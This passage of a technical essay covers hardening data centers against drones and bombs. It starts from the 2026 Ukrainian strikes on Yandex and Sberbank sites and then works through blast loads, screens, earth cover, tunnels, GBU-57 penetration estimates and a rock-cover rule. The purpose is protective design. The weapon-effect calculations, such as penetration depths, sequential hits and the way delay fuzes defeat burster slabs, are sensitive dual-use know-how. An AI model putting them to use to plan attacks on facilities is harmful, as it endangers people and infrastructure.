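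Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, on October 8, set fire to the company's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down completely. The site occupies part of a machine-tool factory and houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) notes that Ukraine may have been aiming at the factory. The next day, drones disabled several modules of the data center in Kaluga, though apparently not all of it. On October 11, a third attack took the Vladimir site offline. A government veterinary agency whose systems failed that day blamed a power outage in the Vladimir region, so the data center may have gone offline because it lost electricity rather than because its halls were damaged.

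Kaluga may simply have been luckier than Sasovo. But dividing a site into blocks with separate walls, power and cooling limits how much a single fire can destroy, and an old factory under one roof is poorly suited to being divided this way.

Yandex had six large data centers and regularly practiced shutting one down and moving its load to the others, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Losing three of them within four days used up the spare capacity. Search, maps, taxis and email were returning by October 12, but the cloud platform remained in emergency mode. Yandex gave no repair date. An industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

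On October 14, drones attacked a large Sberbank data center under construction at Balakovo. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reports that Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, confirmed it was a target. Photographs suggest the building was damaged, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026), and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that satellites detected fires there. None of the three articles gives a repair time.

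Sberbank customers began reporting problems with payments and online banking that morning, according to Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). The strike is unlikely to have caused these problems, because the data center was unfinished and probably wasn't handling customers' payments.

Ordinary data centers have backup generators, several network links and automatic fire suppression, but Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* concludes that they are defenseless against drones unless they occupy Cold War shelters. The exception for shelters is reasonable on engineering grounds, but none of these strikes hit a shelter, so they don't confirm it.

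### How blast and fragments damage a building

An explosive turns into hot gas in a fraction of a millisecond, and the gas drives a shock wave through the air. When the wave reflects off a wall, the pressure on the wall rises to at least twice that of the incoming wave, and close to the explosion it can be eight or more times as high. The push lasts only a few milliseconds, so a heavy wall has barely started to move when the push ends. How far the wall then bends depends mostly on the *impulse*, the pressure added up over the time it acts. Engineers therefore need both the peak pressure and the impulse to predict whether a wall will fail.

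*Scaled distance* allows engineers to compare explosions of different sizes:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the explosion in meters, and W is the mass of explosive in kilograms of TNT. Two explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure, so an attacker who wants the same pressure from twice as far away needs eight times as much explosive.

The standard curves of pressure and impulse against scaled distance appear in UFC 3-340-02, *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions* (2008), a public manual that the U.S. Department of Defense wrote for places such as ammunition plants. Civilian designers usually start with this manual because the department restricts access to its companion on enemy weapons, UFC 3-340-01.

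This example uses a 50-kilogram drone warhead, the size in the older Gerans. Dividing the distance in meters by the cube root of 50, which is 3.68, gives a scaled distance of 0.54 at 2 meters and 2.7 at 10 meters. The pressures and impulses in the table come from the standard curves for an explosion on the ground, and the damage entries are rough estimates based on those values.

| | Explosion 2 m from the wall | Explosion 10 m from the wall |
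|---|---|---|
| Scaled distance | 0.54 m/kg^(1/3) | 2.7 m/kg^(1/3) |
| Peak pressure in the open wave | About 4,300 kPa | About 140 kPa |
| Peak pressure on the wall | About 33,000 kPa | About 430 kPa |
| Greatest impulse on the wall | About 7,700 Pa·s | About 930 Pa·s |
| Metal-clad wall | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Reinforced concrete, 20 cm | Probably fails near the explosion | Cracks but stands |
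| Reinforced concrete, 40 cm | Cracks but probably stands | Little damage |

Normal air pressure is about 100 kPa. The figures are calculated as if the whole 50 kilograms were TNT. This overstates the blast, because part of a real warhead's weight is its steel case.

A typical metal-clad wall is two thin steel sheets with insulation between them and weighs about 15 kilograms per square meter. Dividing the blast's impulse by that mass gives the speed a loose panel would reach. At 10 meters, that is 62 meters per second, more than 200 kilometers an hour. Bolts and light framing can't hold a panel against such a blast, so it tears away and flies into the hall.

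A concrete wall 20 centimeters thick weighs about 480 kilograms per square meter, so the same impulse moves it at only 2 meters per second. If the wall is well reinforced, 4 meters high, and held firmly at top and bottom, its middle would bend by 2 to 4 centimeters before it stopped. The manual measures bending by the angle at the supports, and up to 2 degrees, or about 7 centimeters for this wall, the concrete over the steel bars stays in place.

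At 2 meters the same wall would bend by about 40 centimeters, an angle of about 11 degrees, which is more than ordinary reinforcement can take. A wall twice as thick, with proportionally more steel, would bend by about 4 centimeters. These estimates ignore doors and windows, which usually fail first and let the blast inside.

A warhead's steel case breaks into fragments that start at 1 to 2 kilometers per second and lose speed more slowly with distance than the blast loses pressure. A 10-gram fragment goes only a few centimeters into concrete, but it can pass through sheet steel and puncture a chiller's coils. If a fragment pierces a transformer's tank, the oil leaks out and may burn. A drone that misses a row of chillers by 30 meters can therefore still disable several of them.

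A long-range drone may also arrive with fuel left in its tank. The fuel and the roof insulation can keep burning long after the blast, and the water used to fight the fire falls on the machines below.

### Screens and cages

The cheapest defense is a net, steel mesh or cage that stands a few meters from the building and sets off the warhead early. That distance greatly reduces the damage to a concrete wall. By the manual's formulas, 50 kilograms of TNT touching a reinforced concrete wall can break through about 1.1 meters of it. A wall between about 1.1 and 1.8 meters thick holds but still throws off *spall*, pieces of concrete that fly from the inner face when the stress wave reaches it. From 2 meters away, the same charge should produce spall only in walls thinner than about 20 centimeters.

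A metal-clad hall gains much less from a screen, because even an explosion 10 meters away strips its wall. At best, the screen stops a drone from flying inside before it explodes. This helps somewhat against a small drone, because its fragments then have to cross the gap and pierce the cladding before they reach a rack.

Nets work best against small drones that a pilot steers by video, because the mesh tangles their propellers. In his April 2026 essay *Nowhere Is Safe*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank reports about 800 kilometers of netting over Ukrainian roads and a goal of 4,000 kilometers by the end of the year. A fishing net won't hold a long-range drone such as the Shahed-136, which weighs about 200 kilograms at launch and flies at about 50 meters per second. It hits with roughly 200 times the energy of a 3-kilogram drone at 30 meters per second. Steel mesh or cable on strong posts might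 break it up or trigger the fuze, but the posts and mesh near the explosion will need replacing.

A second drone can fly through the hole the first one made in a screen. A skilled pilot may also find a gap, and any site with vehicles coming and going has gaps. Some small drones carry shaped charges, which focus the explosion into a thin jet of metal that can cross an air gap and still drill a narrow hole through tens of centimeters of concrete. A screen is close to useless against a cruise or ballistic missile.

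Unlike heavier defenses, though, mesh lets air reach outdoor cooling equipment. Kommersant's sources say some Russian data centers are already upgrading the defenses around their outdoor machinery. Mesh overhead and walls of sandbags or gabions (wire baskets full of stones) at the sides would stop most small drones and many fragments while leaving enough airflow for the fans.

### Concrete walls and roofs

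Twenty to 40 centimeters of reinforced concrete will keep out fragments and the blast of a near miss, so it would protect against an attack like the one in Bahrain. To withstand a direct hit from a 50-kilogram charge that explodes on contact, the roof has to be more than a meter thick, with a steel plate underneath to catch concrete that breaks off the underside. The required thickness grows with the cube root of the charge's weight, so a roof would have to be around 1.4 meters thick to stop the newest Gerans, whose warheads total about 104 kilograms.

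A concrete roof one meter thick weighs 2.4 tonnes per square meter, or 24,000 tonnes over a data hall 100 meters on each side. Most large data halls have light steel roofs that could not carry a tenth of that weight, so the owner would have to add columns and foundations between rows of running computers. Thick concrete makes sense mainly for new buildings, or for small rooms holding the equipment that is hardest to replace.

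Ukraine followed this logic with its power grid. It protects large transformers at three levels: gabions and sandbags against fragments, concrete enclosures against drones, and much heavier structures against missiles. Ukrainian officials have reported that Shahed drones hit some of the concrete enclosures directly and the transformers inside kept working. This is probably the closest wartime evidence data center designers have, but a transformer is far smaller than a data hall, and the officials had an interest in defending an expensive program.

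Israel's building code requires a protected room in new apartments, with reinforced concrete walls usually 25 to 40 centimeters thick, a steel door and a steel shutter over the window. These rooms have saved many people from fragments and nearby explosions. But in June 2025 an Iranian ballistic missile hit one directly in Petah Tikva, near Tel Aviv, and killed people inside. The army's Home Front Command said the rooms are not meant to survive a direct hit by a missile of that size.

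A 500-kilogram charge has ten times the explosive of the drone in the example. Exploding in contact with concrete, it would break through about 2.3 meters, a little over twice the thickness the drone could. This estimate doesn't include the effect of the missile's speed. Half a tonne arriving at 1,500 meters per second has as much kinetic energy as about 130 kilograms of TNT releases, and the warhead may be partly inside the concrete when it explodes.

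### A sacrificial slab

A designer who can't make the roof thick enough can put a separate slab above it to take the hit, accepting that the slab will break. The military bunkers described earlier use the same method, called a burster slab, against heavier weapons.

The gap between slab and roof provides much of the protection. A 50-kilogram warhead will break through 30 centimeters of concrete, but if the slab stands 2 or 3 meters above a strong roof, the effect on the roof is more like that of an explosion 2 meters away than one in contact with it. The broken concrete is also a hazard, because a hole 2 meters across in a 30-centimeter slab sends more than 2 tonnes of rubble toward the roof, some of it very fast. Military designers often fill the gap with loose rock, which catches the rubble and spreads the load over a wider area. The rock adds about 1.6 tonnes per square meter for each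 meter of depth.

This defense works against contact fuzes, which set off the weapon when it hits the slab, but a delay fuze can defeat it. A bomb moving at 300 meters per second travels 3 meters in a hundredth of a second, so if its case survives the slab and the fuze waits that long, it can explode at the roof or below it. A second weapon that comes through the same hole doesn't need a strong case, so the slab needs quick repair between raids.

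### Earth cover

Soil is cheap, heavy and easy to repair. Its mass stops fragments within the first meter or so. Two meters of soil add about 3.6 tonnes per square meter, several times the weight of a 40-centimeter concrete roof, so a given impulse moves the roof and soil together much more slowly than it would move the roof alone. The soil also spreads the force from one point over a larger part of the roof.

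A 50-kilogram charge exploding on the surface of ordinary soil digs a crater roughly a meter deep. A drone flying at 50 meters per second won't drive its warhead far into the soil, so a strong concrete roof under 2 meters of soil should survive a direct hit. A bulldozer can refill the crater in an hour, whereas a broken concrete slab takes weeks to replace. Several drones hitting the same spot within minutes could still dig through to the roof, which gives the attacker a reason to spend money on accuracy.

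For decades, the American military has covered the concrete or steel shells of its ammunition magazines with at least 60 centimeters of soil to keep an explosion in one magazine from setting off the next. Designers sized the soil for that purpose, not for bombs landing on top, so the magazines provide evidence about protection from blast and fragments from the side, but little evidence about a direct hit.

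The roof has to support the soil's weight permanently, which favors arches, short spans and many columns. Data center operators want wide open halls, so they would have to accept a different floor plan. The mound also can't cover the doors or air intakes, and the cooling plant has to stand outside it.

Soil cover becomes a problem against bombs with delay fuzes, which go several meters into it before they explode. The roof then has to resist a strong ground shock from close by, unless a burster slab stops the bombs higher up.

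### Steve Blank's shallow tunnels

Blank argues in his essay that the United States should put its most valuable equipment in shallow tunnels, including prefabricated ones set in a trench and covered with soil. He writes, without offering test data, that a tunnel 15 to 30 feet down (4.6 to 9.1 meters) resists most munitions that strike from above and "survives anything short of a bunker-buster".

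He is right about drones, by a wide margin. The crater from a 50-kilogram warhead would reach through about a fifth of the soil over his shallowest tunnel. That soil also stops anti-tank weapons that dive onto a vehicle's roof, which carry only a few kilograms of explosive. If a missile with a 500-kilogram warhead exploded on contact, it would leave a crater around 2 meters deep in ordinary soil. More than half of the 4.6 meters of cover would remain, though the tunnel lining might crack.

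The claim fails for an ordinary bomb with a delay fuze. Soil is soft enough for the case of a standard American 2,000-pound bomb to survive the impact, even though the bomb is not a bunker-buster. For such a bomb striking at 300 meters per second, a penetration formula from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, gives a depth of about 5 meters in dense, cemented sand and 9 meters in looser sand. That covers Blank's whole range of depths. The bomb contains more than 400 kilograms of explosive and would probably crush a concrete tunnel within a few meters. Rock or a burster slab on top would change the result, but Blank is describing tunnels built quickly and cheaply in whatever ground a base has.

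The attacker needs an aircraft that can survive within the bomb's short gliding range, so a country with working air defenses might reasonably accept the risk. A data center operator in the Gulf who plans only for Iranian drones could use Blank's depth with some confidence, but one who plans for ballistic missiles would want to know whether their warheads explode on contact or can survive impact and burrow into the ground.

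Blank also cites Gaza, where Israel had destroyed only about 40 percent of the tunnels after two and a half years of war. This is weak evidence of how strong tunnels are, because Hamas dug hundreds of kilometers of them in secret and Israel first had to find each one. A data center has a known address, a construction permit and a power line leading to it. The trench for prefabricated tunnels would be visible in satellite images for months, so most of the concealment that Blank counts as a benefit would be lost before any servers were installed.

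A small drone can fly into a tunnel through an open entrance, although Blank writes that a drone can't enter one through a door or window. An explosion inside is worse than the same explosion outdoors, because the walls channel the blast along the tunnel and it weakens much more slowly. The entrance needs a blast door, and preferably a bend before it.

AI data centers are also difficult to put underground because of their size. Blank imagines a machine that bores a 12-foot (3.7-meter) tunnel at about 100 meters a week. The 7,000 racks of a gigawatt campus, each about 60 centimeters wide, would stretch 4.2 kilometers in a single row. One machine would need 42 weeks to bore that length, not counting the space for pumps, pipes and switchgear, which also have to go underground.

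## How penetrating bombs dig, and how much rock stops them

Explosive makes up nearly half the weight of an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb. The bomb's fairly thin steel case can survive hitting soil but is likely to split on hard rock. The BLU-109, a penetrator of about the same weight, has a case 2.5 centimeters thick and only about 240 kilograms of explosive. Its designers accepted the smaller charge so that the bomb could explode below the surface.

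### From impact to rest

A penetrator hitting rock first throws out a shallow crater of broken pieces, then cuts a hole not much wider than itself. The rock's strength slows it, because the rock has to crush and crack before the nose can pass. The rock's inertia also slows it, because the nose has to push rock sideways out of its path. *The B61-based "Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator"*, a study of a proposed nuclear weapon, puts the inertial pressure at half the rock's density times the square of the speed. In granite that is about 120 megapascals (MPa) at 300 meters per second and 330 MPa at 500.

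Both forces act on the bomb's frontal area, while its mass keeps it moving, so depth depends on the bomb's mass per square meter of frontal area. At the same speed, a longer bomb of the same width goes deeper because it has more mass behind the same area, and the pressure on its nose is no higher.

A penetrator also has to hit fairly straight. If it arrives tilted, the rock pushes harder on one side of the nose, and the case may bend or the bomb may turn. According to the National Research Council, one American design works best when its path is within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the surface and its body is tilted less than 2 degrees from that path. Steep or broken ground makes both conditions harder to meet.

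A faster bomb digs deeper only while its case keeps its shape. At 1,000 meters per second, the inertial pressure in granite is about 1,300 MPa, close to the strength of very good steel, and the nose begins to blunt and wear away. *Numerical Analysis of the Stability of Underground Granite Chamber* (2025) cites laboratory tests in which small steel rods hit granite at 1,100 to 1,800 meters per second and lost more mass at higher speeds. Schiff points out in *Nuclear Bunker Busters* that every combination of penetrator and target has a best speed, above which the hole gets shallower.

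Bombs from aircraft don't fall that fast. The National Research Council treats 500 meters per second as a reasonable maximum for a heavy bomb dropped from high altitude. At these lower speeds, bending and cracking are bigger dangers to the case than erosion.

### Young's equation

Engineers usually estimate depth with an equation fitted to test results. The best-known one comes from C. W. Young, who published the first version at Sandia National Laboratories in 1967. Sandia's penetration program has since run more than 3,000 tests, mostly in soil. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, gives the current version for soil, rock and concrete:

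D = 0.000018 · S · N · (m/A)^0.7 · (V − 30.5)

- D is the distance the bomb travels into the ground, in meters, measured along its path.
- S is the penetrability of the target, a number without units. It is below 1 for most hard rock and can exceed 20 for very soft clay.
- N describes the nose. It is about 0.86 for a fairly blunt curved nose and about 1 for the sharper shape that designers prefer against hard targets.
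- m is the bomb's mass in kilograms, and A is its cross-section in square meters.
- V is the impact speed in meters per second.

Young's original constant for feet and pounds converts to 0.0000181, while the National Research Council uses 0.0000175. The difference of about 3 percent is much smaller than the uncertainty about the rock.

For rock, Young calculates S from two properties:

S = 2.7 · (f · Q)^−0.3

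f is the compressive strength, in MPa, of an unbroken sample, and Q is a quality score from 0.1 to 1 that falls as the rock becomes more cracked or weathered. Because the exponent is small, doubling the strength reduces the depth by only 19 percent. Cracks can matter as much as strength. A bomb goes 57 percent deeper in highly fractured rock (Q of 0.2) than in massive rock (Q of 0.9) of the same type.

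The equation holds for impact speeds between 61 and about 1,220 meters per second, if the bomb stays intact and travels in a nearly straight line. It is doubtful for depths under about three bomb diameters. Young puts the equation's own error at 10 to 20 percent, but the value of S for rock can be off by 20 percent to a factor of two, depending on how well geologists know the site. In rock tests, penetrators have gone up to 50 percent deeper than predicted, according to the National Research Council.

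### The GBU-57 and the 200-foot figure

The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator is 20.5 feet (6.2 meters) long and 31.5 inches (0.80 meters) wide, according to We Are The Mighty's *The Massive Ordnance Penetrator is a 30000 pound bunker buster bomb*. It weighs 30,000 pounds (13,600 kilograms). More than 5,300 pounds (2,400 kilograms) of that is explosive, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007), published after the agency detonated one in a tunnel in New Mexico. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* dates the bomb's first flight to 2008 and its first combat use to June 2025, against Iranian nuclear sites.

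The bomb's cross-section is 0.50 square meters, so it carries about 27,000 kilograms per square meter. Raised to the power 0.7, that is about 1,267. At 300 meters per second, Young's equation becomes:

D = 0.000018 × S × N × 1,267 × 269.5 = 6.1 × S × N

With S and N both equal to 1, the bomb stops after about 6 meters. The table keeps N at 1 and varies S for different types of ground. It also includes an impact speed of 500 meters per second, because the Air Force does not publish the actual speed and 300 meters per second may be too low. A bomb falling 12 kilometers without air resistance would hit the ground at about 485 meters per second.

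| Ground | S | Depth at 300 m/s | Depth at 500 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, massive granite | 0.57 | 3.5 m | 6 m |
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 4.7 m | 8 m |
| Weak rock | 1.3 | 8 m | 14 m |
| Dense, cemented sand | 3 | 18 m | 32 m |
| Silty clay | 8 | 49 m | 86 m |

When the bomb hits medium-strength rock at 300 meters per second, it stops in about three hundredths of a second. Its fuze and explosive have to survive an average deceleration of almost 1,000 times gravity, with a peak perhaps 50 percent higher.

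A journalist at the American radio network NPR ran the same calculation and got 7.9 meters for medium-strength rock and 80 meters for silty clay, according to Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025). Those results imply an impact speed of about 500 meters per second.

News reports usually say the GBU-57 penetrates 200 feet (about 60 meters), but they disagree about the material. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says "ground", We Are The Mighty says reinforced concrete or soil, and SlashGear's *How Deep Can A Bunker Buster Bomb Go?* says reinforced concrete or rock. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing gets order for eight Massive Ordnance Penetrator bunker-busting super bombs* gives 200 feet of 5,000-psi (34 MPa) concrete, then 26 feet (7.9 meters) of reinforced concrete in the next sentence. None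 of these sources gives an impact speed or cites a test.

Young's equation makes a depth of 60 meters plausible in soil but not in medium-strength rock. At an impact speed of 300 meters per second, reaching that depth requires an S of about 10, which means moist clay or loose fill. At 500 meters per second, it requires an S of about 5.6, typical of uncemented sand or stiff clay. To reach 60 meters in medium-strength rock, the bomb would have to hit at about 3,500 meters per second, which is nearly three times the equation's upper limit and far faster than any bomb dropped from an aircraft. Schiff used a different penetration formula and also concluded that the 200-foot figure must refer to soil, and that the bomb would penetrate less than 20 meters of rock.

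The 26-foot (7.9-meter) figure is much more believable. Young's method gives 7.8 meters for ordinary reinforced concrete at 500 meters per second. Scaling up from the GBU-28, an older American penetrator in the 5,000-pound class, gives a similar depth. The GBU-28 can go through 6 meters of concrete or roughly 30 meters of earth, according to the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organization. The GBU-57 weighs more than six times as much, but it is also much wider, so it has only about 37 percent more mass per square meter of frontal area. By Young's equation, it should go about a quarter deeper, or 7.5 meters into the same concrete.

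The public evidence from a real test in hard rock is a photograph and a recollection. In TWZ's *Los Alamos Scientist's Insights On The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator*, Gary Stradling, a former Defense Threat Reduction Agency official, describes standing at a hole that a GBU-57 had made in a mountain at White Sands, New Mexico. The hole led down to a chamber that the agency had mined as a target. His account shows that the bomb can break into a chamber in hard rock, but he doesn't give the chamber's depth, so the account doesn't establish how much rock the bomb can penetrate.

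### What the explosion does to the rock

A penetrator can destroy a room without reaching it. When the charge explodes at the bottom of the hole, the gas crushes the nearest rock to powder and small pieces. Farther out, the stress wave is too weak to crush rock, but it stretches the rock around the charge and opens cracks that run outward. Beyond the cracks, the rock shakes and springs back. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Calculation Theory and Method of Safety Layer Thickness* that a protected room should be in this outer zone.

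Burying an explosion strengthens the shock. In the American curve that Wang and colleagues use for nuclear explosions, a fully buried explosion puts 17 times as much energy into the ground as one that touches the surface. The ratio is different for ordinary explosives.

Engineers measure ground shock by *peak particle velocity*, the highest speed at which the rock itself moves as the wave passes. Zhou (2002), in *Dynamic Response and Tunnel Damage from Explosion Loading*, a presentation from Singapore's defense technology agency, gives a cautious formula for a charge packed tightly in good rock:

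v = 5 · Z^−1.5

Here v is in meters per second, and Z is scaled distance, calculated as for blast in air. Zhou also lists the damage that earlier researchers found in test tunnels at different ground speeds. The last column below uses the formula to convert those speeds into distances from the GBU-57's 2,400 kilograms of explosive, counted as TNT.

| Ground speed | Unlined tunnel | Lined tunnel | Distance from a GBU-57 explosion |
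|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | Joints move, loose rock falls | | About 90 m or more |
| 1 m/s | | Lining cracks | 39 m |
| 2 m/s | Rock breaks off in places | | 25 m |
| 4 m/s | Parts of the tunnel fail | | 16 m |
| 7.4 m/s | | Parts of the tunnel fail | 10 m |
| 12 m/s | Most of the tunnel fails | | 7.5 m |

The thresholds are less certain than the table suggests. A Chinese scale that Zhou also cites puts partial collapse in hard rock at only 0.8 to 1.1 meters per second. Definitions of damage vary, and the rock differed between tests.

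Roofs fail mostly through spall, in which slabs of rock break off and drop or fly into the room. The stress wave first compresses the rock, which rock resists well. At the roof of the room, the rock has nothing to push against, so the wave reflects back upward as tension, and rock is weak under tension. Zhou calculates that spall can begin in granite at a ground speed of about 0.74 meters per second. A stronger wave breaks off several layers, one after another. In American tests in sandstone, a ground speed of 4 meters per second should have produced about four slabs, the first between 1 and 4 meters thick.

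The granite simulation mentioned earlier models both the impact and the explosion of a bomb like the GBU-28, with 300 kilograms of TNT, above a chamber 20 meters down. The impact alone moves the roof at only 0.145 meters per second. The explosion moves it at 0.85 meters per second, just below the study's damage threshold of 0.96, and the study concludes that 19 meters of granite would be enough to protect the chamber. When the same charge explodes in unbroken rock, the roof moves at 1.48 meters per second because the gas has no open hole to escape through.

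In that simulation, the bomb hits at 1,196 meters per second, more than twice as fast as it could fall. A slower bomb would explode farther above the room, so 19 meters is probably a conservative figure for a single hit. But the simulation leaves out the joints, layers and water that real granite usually has.

### Joints, bolts and linings

Joints, the natural cracks that run through rock, absorb part of a stress wave, so the shock fades faster in broken rock than in solid rock. At a scaled distance of 2, Zhou's formula for poor rock gives about a third of the ground speed in good rock. But joints also cut the roof into blocks, and a block with joints on every side can fall out after a light shake. A GBU-57 exploding more than 90 meters from an old mine with a bare roof could bring loose stones down on the servers without damaging the mine itself.

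Steel mesh and sprayed concrete (shotcrete) catch the small pieces, and rock bolts hold the larger ones. A bolt is a steel rod, often several meters long, that crews anchor in a hole drilled into the roof. It has to reach past the slab that might break off and stretch to absorb its energy. A slab one meter thick that moves at 2 meters per second has about 5 kilojoules of energy per square meter. A bolt that holds 150 kilonewtons while it stretches by 5 centimeters absorbs 7.5 kilojoules, but one that snaps after 5 millimeters absorbs a tenth of that. The Swedish armed forces require stretching bolts in all their rock facilities.

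Zhou concludes that ordinary bolts and steel-fiber shotcrete are enough in sound rock when the ground moves at 2 to 4 meters per second. A full concrete lining raises the ground speed at which parts of a tunnel fail from about 4 to 7.4 meters per second. For a GBU-57 explosion, that adds about as much protection as 6 more meters of rock. A lining could therefore be useful where the hill isn't high enough, though it will crack long before it fails.

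Singapore and Sweden tested such a tunnel in granite-like rock. They exploded 10 tonnes of TNT in a chamber and monitored a second tunnel, supported with bolts and shotcrete, about 13 meters away. The average ground speed at its wall was 1.4 meters per second. The wall showed no visible damage and the lights stayed on. In a later test with 10 tonnes of explosive inside artillery shells, some shotcrete fell to the floor, but the lights stayed on again.

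This is good evidence that bolts and shotcrete work at that ground speed. It doesn't show that a tunnel can survive a bomb with a 10-tonne charge at 13 meters, because the test charge stood in a large chamber where the air cushioned the rock. For the same charge packed into rock, Zhou's formula gives a ground speed of 10.8 meters per second, nearly eight times what the gauges recorded.

Servers also need protection from the shaking. If the ground shakes at 100 hertz with a peak speed of 2 meters per second, its acceleration reaches about 130 times gravity, which could break solder joints, connectors or disk drives in a rack bolted to the floor. But the rock moves only about 3 millimeters, so springs or rubber mounts with a few centimeters of travel can absorb most of the shock. The coolant pipes must be able to move as far as the racks do.

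### How deep repeated hits go

An attacker with accurate bombs can drop several down the same hole. Stradling recalls colleagues discussing "sequential miracles", in which each bomb passes through rock loosened by the previous one. He says they were both optimistic and skeptical about the idea.

Young gives rock rubble an S of 2 to 4, so by Young's equation a bomb travels roughly four times as far through rubble as through medium-strength rock. In the granite simulation, 300 kilograms of TNT badly damaged the rock for about 3 meters around the charge. Scaling that up to a GBU-57 gives a rough estimate of 6 meters.

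On those figures, with an S of 3 for rubble, the first GBU-57 to hit medium-strength rock at 500 meters per second stops at 8 meters and breaks the rock to a depth of 14 meters. The second passes through the rubble, reaches solid rock at about 370 meters per second, and stops at 20 meters. The third stops at 29 meters. Later bombs add little depth, because a bomb that hits at 500 meters per second can travel only about 32 meters through rubble.

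These are nearly perfect hits. If each bomb has a circular error probable of 3 meters, the second has about a 75 percent chance of landing within 6 meters of the first, where the rock is already damaged. Its chance of landing within 1 meter is only about 4 percent. Rubble may also turn a bomb sideways. Real attacks would therefore usually dig less than this, but a designer can't rely on that.

### A rule for cover

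These pieces combine into a simple rule:

cover = depth reached by the last bomb + damage distance + margin

Cover here means the thickness of sound rock above the roof, measured where the rock is thinnest. Loose soil and weathered rock on top add much less protection.

The table applies the rule to medium-strength rock, an impact speed of 500 meters per second, and a room reinforced with bolts and shotcrete, which can withstand ground motion of 2 meters per second. The margin is half the sum of the other two terms, and the totals are rounded to the nearest 5 meters.

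| Weapon | Depth, one hit | Depth, three hits in one hole | Damage distance | Cover for one hit | Cover for three hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2,000-pound guided bomb | 2 m | 9 m | 8–14 m | 15 m | 35 m |
| 2,000-pound penetrator (BLU-109) | 3.5 m | 13 m | 11 m | 20 m | 35 m |
| 5,000-pound penetrator (GBU-28) | 6.5 m | 21 m | 12 m | 30 m | 50 m |
| GBU-57 | 8 m | 29 m | 25 m | 50 m | 80 m |

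The ordinary bomb's case will probably break near the surface, where the explosion might move the ground 40 percent as fast as a buried explosion would. But a third bomb may explode deep in rubble, and each carries more explosive than the BLU-109, so three hits from either weapon require about the same cover.

These estimates are for a first sketch of a site, and each could be wrong by a third or more. The margin covers one bad error at a time. If the GBU-57 went twice as deep as predicted, the depth and damage distance would add up to 41 meters. If damage began at 1 meter per second instead of 2, they would add up to 47 meters. With both errors, the total would be 55 meters, more than the 50 meters in the table.

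The type of rock makes only a small difference to how much cover is needed against a single GBU-57. The bomb digs 8 meters deeper in weak rock than in strong granite, but the shock fades faster in weak rock, so the rule gives about 50 meters of rock cover for weak rock and 45 for granite. Bombs dig much deeper with repeated hits or in soil, so the type of ground matters more in those cases.

By this rule, Pionen's 30 meters of granite would be just about enough against one 5,000-pound penetrator, if its roof has suitable bolts and the new rooms lie under the full 30 meters. The 61 to 67 meters at Boyers would be enough for one GBU-57 but not for three good hits. A few meters of desert sand would not protect a hall against any weapon in the table.

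Digging deeper is usually the defender's cheapest option. Raymond Jeanloz, a scientist who worked on the National Research Council's study, told NPR that it is easier and cheaper to dig deeper than to penetrate to that depth. In a mountain, an extra 30 meters of cover may need only a longer access tunnel. On flat ground, it means a deeper shaft, more pumping, and a longer run for every pipe and cable.

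### Strong concrete, boulders and voids

Where there is no mountain, a designer can build a hard layer above the room. Stronger concrete helps, but not in proportion to its strength. By Young's equation, a GBU-57 that hits at 500 meters per second goes 7.8 meters into ordinary 35 MPa concrete and 5 meters into 150 MPa concrete, so more than quadrupling the strength reduces the depth by only about a third. Young had few test results for concrete above about 125 MPa, so the 5-meter figure is a guess based on little data. *Prediction of Concrete Penetration Using Forrestal's Formula*, a Norwegian comparison, notes that the many formulas for concrete disagree.

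Some published claims far overstate how well strong concrete resists penetration. Schiff cites figures that put the GBU-57's penetration depth at 18 meters in 34 MPa concrete and 2.4 meters in 69 MPa concrete. No common formula gives a more than sevenfold drop in depth when the strength doubles.

A layer has to stop the bomb and then survive its explosion. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical thickness calculation for concrete shelter subjected to projectile penetration*, calculate the thickness needed by adding the depth of the hole the bomb digs, the depth of concrete the charge crushes below it, and the depth that spalls off the underside. They tested the method against blast experiments and applied it to five penetrators. For the GBU-57, 2,400 kilograms of TNT in contact with ordinary concrete would break through nearly 4 meters. To do both, a layer of 150 MPa concrete would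 have to be at least 9 meters thick, and covering a hall 100 meters on each side would take about 90,000 cubic meters of it.

Layering different materials reduces the amount of concrete needed. The command bunker described earlier, from the National Research Council, has 11 meters of soil, crushed rock and two slabs above a 2-meter roof. Young's method for layered targets suggests that a BLU-109 at 300 meters per second would stop in the second slab, nearly 8 meters down. A GBU-28 at the same speed would stop inside the roof, and its explosion would wreck the room below. At 500 meters per second, it would go through the roof into the room.

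Boulders protect a structure by turning the bomb. When the nose strikes the side of a large boulder, the impact pushes it hard sideways, which can bend the case or swing the bomb around so that it hits the next layer broadside. Boulders are poor at limiting depth, since Young gives a boulder field with air gaps an S of 2 to 3, similar to dense sand. To turn a bomb, they probably have to be at least as wide as it is. The 20-centimeter stones in one of the council's examples are about half as wide as a BLU-109 and a quarter as wide as a GBU-57, so they would spread the load and catch rubble but do little to turn either bomb.

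An empty space can also help. A bomb that leaves a slab at an angle has nothing around it to straighten its path, and it may start to tumble before it reaches the next slab. If it explodes in the gap, the air weakens the shock, as it did in the Singapore tests. *Ground shock mitigation with explosion energy coupling reduction* proposes a buried concrete honeycomb to reduce the energy that a bomb passes into the soil. A fuze that senses layers and gaps can delay the explosion until the bomb is past them, so a designer should count boulders and voids as extra protection and still provide the full cover in the table.

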